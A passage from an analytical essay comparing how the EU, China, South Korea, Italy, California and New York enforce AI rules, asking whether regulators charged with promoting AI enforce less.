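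Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own political group, has criticized the office's record, saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Zenner runs Voss's office, so their criticisms are not entirely independent. The same newsletter summarizes a New York Times investigation, which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that small budgets and staffs had hampered enforcement.

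The office has looked willing to act in its first four months, however. It questioned dozens of companies within weeks and pressed two of the largest for more information, even though the American government opposes international AI rules. The Commission took about as long to open its first case under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. Duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December. Two years later, in December 2025, it fined X €120 million. At that pace, an AI case opened this month would end in late 2028, long after developers had replaced the models involved.

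Proposals for where to move the office vary widely. Zenner and Koomen want a forum of existing EU regulators in 2027, followed by a digital enforcement agency under the EU's 2028–2034 budget. The agency would take over from an existing body that manages health and digital programs, and could investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. Other experts have also called for a European digital agency to close the enforcement gap (Euronews, *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, 2026).

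One obstacle to a separate agency is the Meroni doctrine, a line of EU court rulings that limits how much discretion the Commission can give one. Deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable requires much discretion. National governments also tend to defend their own regulators. A forum would avoid both problems, but Zenner and Koomen admit that it would have no binding authority and could not resist geopolitical pressure.

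More staff would be easier to provide. Christoph cites the policy group Pour Demain, which recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the safety unit has now. Pour Demain and other groups have also asked for the means to verify developers' claims about their own models, because the strictest duties rely on the companies' declarations. An agency with 40 safety specialists would still depend on those declarations even if it were independent.

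### China's Cyberspace Administration

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also, under its party name, the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission, so it is much closer to political power than an ordinary regulator. It mainly polices online content, data and network security.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies, including the state's economic planner, issued China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. An earlier draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final rules dropped these fines, relied on penalties in other laws, and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. They also require officials to give equal weight to development and security, so the CAC has some duty to consider growth, but promoting the industry is mainly the job of other ministries.

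A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must first pass a security assessment and register the chatbot. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered. These requirements can block a product before release without a fine, so a count of fines would miss it. Most Western regulators have no equivalent power.

The CAC also runs campaigns against particular abuses. It started one against the misuse of AI in April 2025, and reported the results of the first stage that June:

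- more than 3,500 AI products dealt with, including apps and agents
- more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content removed
- more than 3,700 accounts punished

These numbers are large for less than two months, but the CAC reported them itself and did not separate serious cases from trivial ones. There were about 270 removed items for every product. A campaign can delete a huge number of posts without changing how any company builds a model.

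Some of the targets would count as safety problems in any country. The first stage covered apps that remove people's clothes in photographs, tools that copy a face or voice without consent, and poor security at AI companies. The second covered impersonation and harm to children, but also rumors. Chinese officials can use "rumor" to mean a fraudulent medical claim or criticism that embarrasses the government, so readers cannot tell from the total how much of the work was political.

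The 2024 version of the technical standard that companies used to prepare for their assessments listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group was content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others included discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A service had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. It also had to avoid refusing too many ordinary questions about subjects such as China's political system and history. Engineers use the same filters and tests for all these risks, so a company's work on censorship also helps it block dangerous requests.

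A safety framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025 discusses more extreme dangers, such as loss of human control and the use of AI to make weapons. The framework is only guidance, however, and the campaign's published totals concern content and consumer products. The CAC's enforcement record therefore shows strong control over the content AI produces for the public, but provides much less evidence about the risks that Western safety institutes test for.

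The CAC can also punish a large company severely. In July 2022, it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.03 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for breaking data and cybersecurity laws. The investigation had begun two days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and many observers thought the listing had angered officials. A body so close to political leaders can be very strict when they want it to be, but it is unclear from this case whether it would be equally strict with a developer they want to succeed.

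### South Korea's science ministry

South Korea's AI Framework Act, often called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for both aims in the Act's full title, developing AI and building trust in it. The ministry funds computing power and research, and runs a competition to build Korean foundation models. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister when the law took effect, had previously led LG's AI research company, which was one of the first five teams chosen for that competition. The ministry would have to investigate companies that it also funds, although none of this is evidence of favoritism.

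The law requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and lending. Companies have extra safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. When the law took effect, officials said no Korean model reached this threshold. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

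The maximum fine under the AI law is 30 million won, about $20,000, even for companies that ignore an order to stop or correct a violation. The same maximum applies to companies that fail to give the required notices or do not appoint a representative. The privacy commission's record fine on Coupang was more than 20,000 times that amount.

The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. During that time, it planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious harm, and to run a help desk for companies. The first ordinary fines therefore could not come before late January 2027. The lack of fines so far results from this policy, so it is not evidence that companies have complied.

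Civil society groups say that the law's penalties are too small, that it bans no uses of AI, and that it gives few rights to the people AI affects. For instance, a hospital that uses a diagnostic system counts as a user, but the patient may not. Startups say that the duties are vague and came too quickly. In a survey of 101 Korean AI startups before the law took effect, only 2% had a proper plan for complying.

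The startups' complaint is the best defense of the grace period. Fining a small company for misunderstanding a new rule would achieve little, and the EU gave developers of general-purpose models a year before its enforcement powers began. But the EU's delay was set in law and ended on schedule, whereas South Korea's ministry chose the delay itself and gave only a minimum length. A long grace period from a ministry that promotes AI would fit the theory that officials neglect work with less visible results. It would also fit the simpler explanation that both the government and the legislature wanted a gentle law, since the legislature set the maximum fine.

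### Italy's independent and government authorities

Italy has both kinds of authority. Parliament elects the four members of the country's data protection authority (DPA) for non-renewable seven-year terms. The DPA has no duty to help the AI industry, and it acted against chatbots earlier than almost any other regulator.

In March 2023, the DPA ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after the company gave users more information, let them object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check. In December 2024, the DPA fined OpenAI €15 million for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, among other violations. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

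The DPA has treated other companies similarly. In February 2023, it blocked Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, from using Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children. It later fined Replika's developer €5 million. In January 2025, it asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Two days after asking, the DPA ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

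The urgent orders achieved more than the fines. OpenAI changed its service within a month of the first order, while the fine against it took 21 months and a court then canceled it. That fine made up three-quarters of the €20 million total from the two fines. The authority's independence let it act quickly against famous companies but did not make its decisions legally sound. Orders can also be less effective than they look, because people can often still reach a blocked service through the web.

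The cases concern privacy, age checks and legal grounds for using data. None required the DPA to decide whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the DPA lacks the staff to test that. Its record is good evidence that an independent body will confront AI companies under a law it knows well, but much weaker evidence about how such a body would handle technical safety.

Italy chose two agencies under the prime minister to implement the AI Act. A law that took effect in October 2025 made the National Cybersecurity Agency responsible for supervising AI systems on the market, and the Agency for Digital Italy responsible for approving and overseeing the organizations that check high-risk systems. The same law also requires the digital agency to promote AI innovation and development, and the cybersecurity agency to promote AI in cybersecurity. The data protection authority had asked for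 a leading role because it was already independent and experienced, but it kept only its existing privacy powers.

The government had some reason to choose the cybersecurity agency, since the agency has technical staff and AI systems create risks that have nothing to do with personal data. The DPA's block on ChatGPT had also annoyed ministers, one of whom called it excessive. The government may have chosen the regulator's home to suit the enforcement it wanted, although nobody has shown that the block determined its choice.

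Comparing the agencies' actions with the DPA's today would be unfair, because the DPA has enforced the GDPR since 2018, while the EU has postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027. A useful comparison will require cases that both could take up, such as an employer's use of a system that uses personal data to rank job applicants.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but only the attorney general can take them to court. Britain tried a similar separation of reporting and enforcement in cybersecurity.

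Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor who worries about losing AI companies cannot dismiss the person who enforces the law. The attorney general has no duty to promote the industry, but does have political ambitions and many other laws to enforce.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one penalty could cost such a company at most 0.2% of its revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. Research that Schwab and colleagues cite found that the law does not require companies to report near misses and provides no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count.

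Attorney General Rob Bonta's best-known actions on AI have used older powers. In January 2026, his office opened an investigation into xAI over sexual images that its chatbot Grok made of real people without their consent. Two days later, the office formally demanded that the company stop. It moved much faster than Ofcom did in its investigation of X over the same chatbot, although sending a demand is easier than reaching a final decision.

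The attorney general also supervises charities, and OpenAI began as one. When the company restructured in October 2025, it needed Bonta not to oppose the plan. He agreed in return for several commitments, including protection for the safety committee's authority. He also welcomed OpenAI's promise to remain in California. Bonta has no mandate to promote the industry, but he was evidently still pleased to keep a valuable company in the state. American bank examiners have shown a similar concern for local prosperity.

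New York put its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office can write rules and will oversee large developers, which will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The attorney general will seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

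There are good reasons for a financial regulator like New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee AI safety. The department is used to examining wealthy companies that know more than it does, and it charges them for the cost of supervision. It also has a reputation for strictness. In 2012, it reached a $340 million settlement with the bank Standard Chartered over Iranian transactions before federal agencies had finished their own case.

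State law requires the department to foster the growth of New York's financial industry. That duty does not cover AI developers, so the department can promote finance while policing AI. The governor appoints its head with the state senate's consent, which makes the department less independent than California's attorney general. Its strict reputation comes from regulating banks, which need its permission to operate. AI developers do not need a license from New York, so the new office will have less leverage over them.

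Both states also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Whichever office is in charge, a state might enforce its law cautiously to avoid giving the task force a good test case.

### Promotional duties and older powers

These cases seem at first to support the worry that authorities responsible for promoting AI will enforce less. China's Cyberspace Administration, Italy's data protection authority and California's attorney general have all told companies to stop doing something, and none of them exists to promote AI. South Korea's ministry and the EU's AI Office both promote AI. The ministry postponed its fines, and the AI Office has so far only requested information.

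But the same cases divide in another way:

| | Could already use older laws | Depends mainly on a new AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no duty to promote AI | China's Cyberspace Administration, Italy's DPA, California's attorney general | New York's AI office |
| Clear duty to promote AI | None | EU's AI Office, South Korea's science ministry, Italy's two agencies |

All three bodies that have told companies to stop something could use laws that predate the current AI rules. Every body with a clear duty to promote AI has had to wait for a new law to pass and take effect. Older powers therefore explain the difference in enforcement at least as well as promotional duties do. Separating the two explanations would require a body that promotes AI and has long-established powers, and the comparison includes none.

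Independence explains enforcement less well. Italy's data protection authority is among the most independent of the seven bodies and China's Cyberspace Administration is probably the least, yet both have acted often. They differ in their willingness to go against their governments. The Italian authority blocked a service that ministers wanted to keep, and it is hard to imagine the Chinese one doing the same.

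Seven bodies are too few for a statistical test, and they enforce different laws on different subjects. A slightly better comparison will be possible in January 2027, when New York's law takes effect and South Korea's grace period could end. Both offices will then be applying new AI laws, but only the Korean one will have a duty to promote AI. If New York opens cases and South Korea extends its grace period, the argument against giving regulators that duty will be a little stronger. The comparison will still be limited, because New York's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is about 150 times South Korea's maximum fine, and the two offices will mostly supervise different companies.
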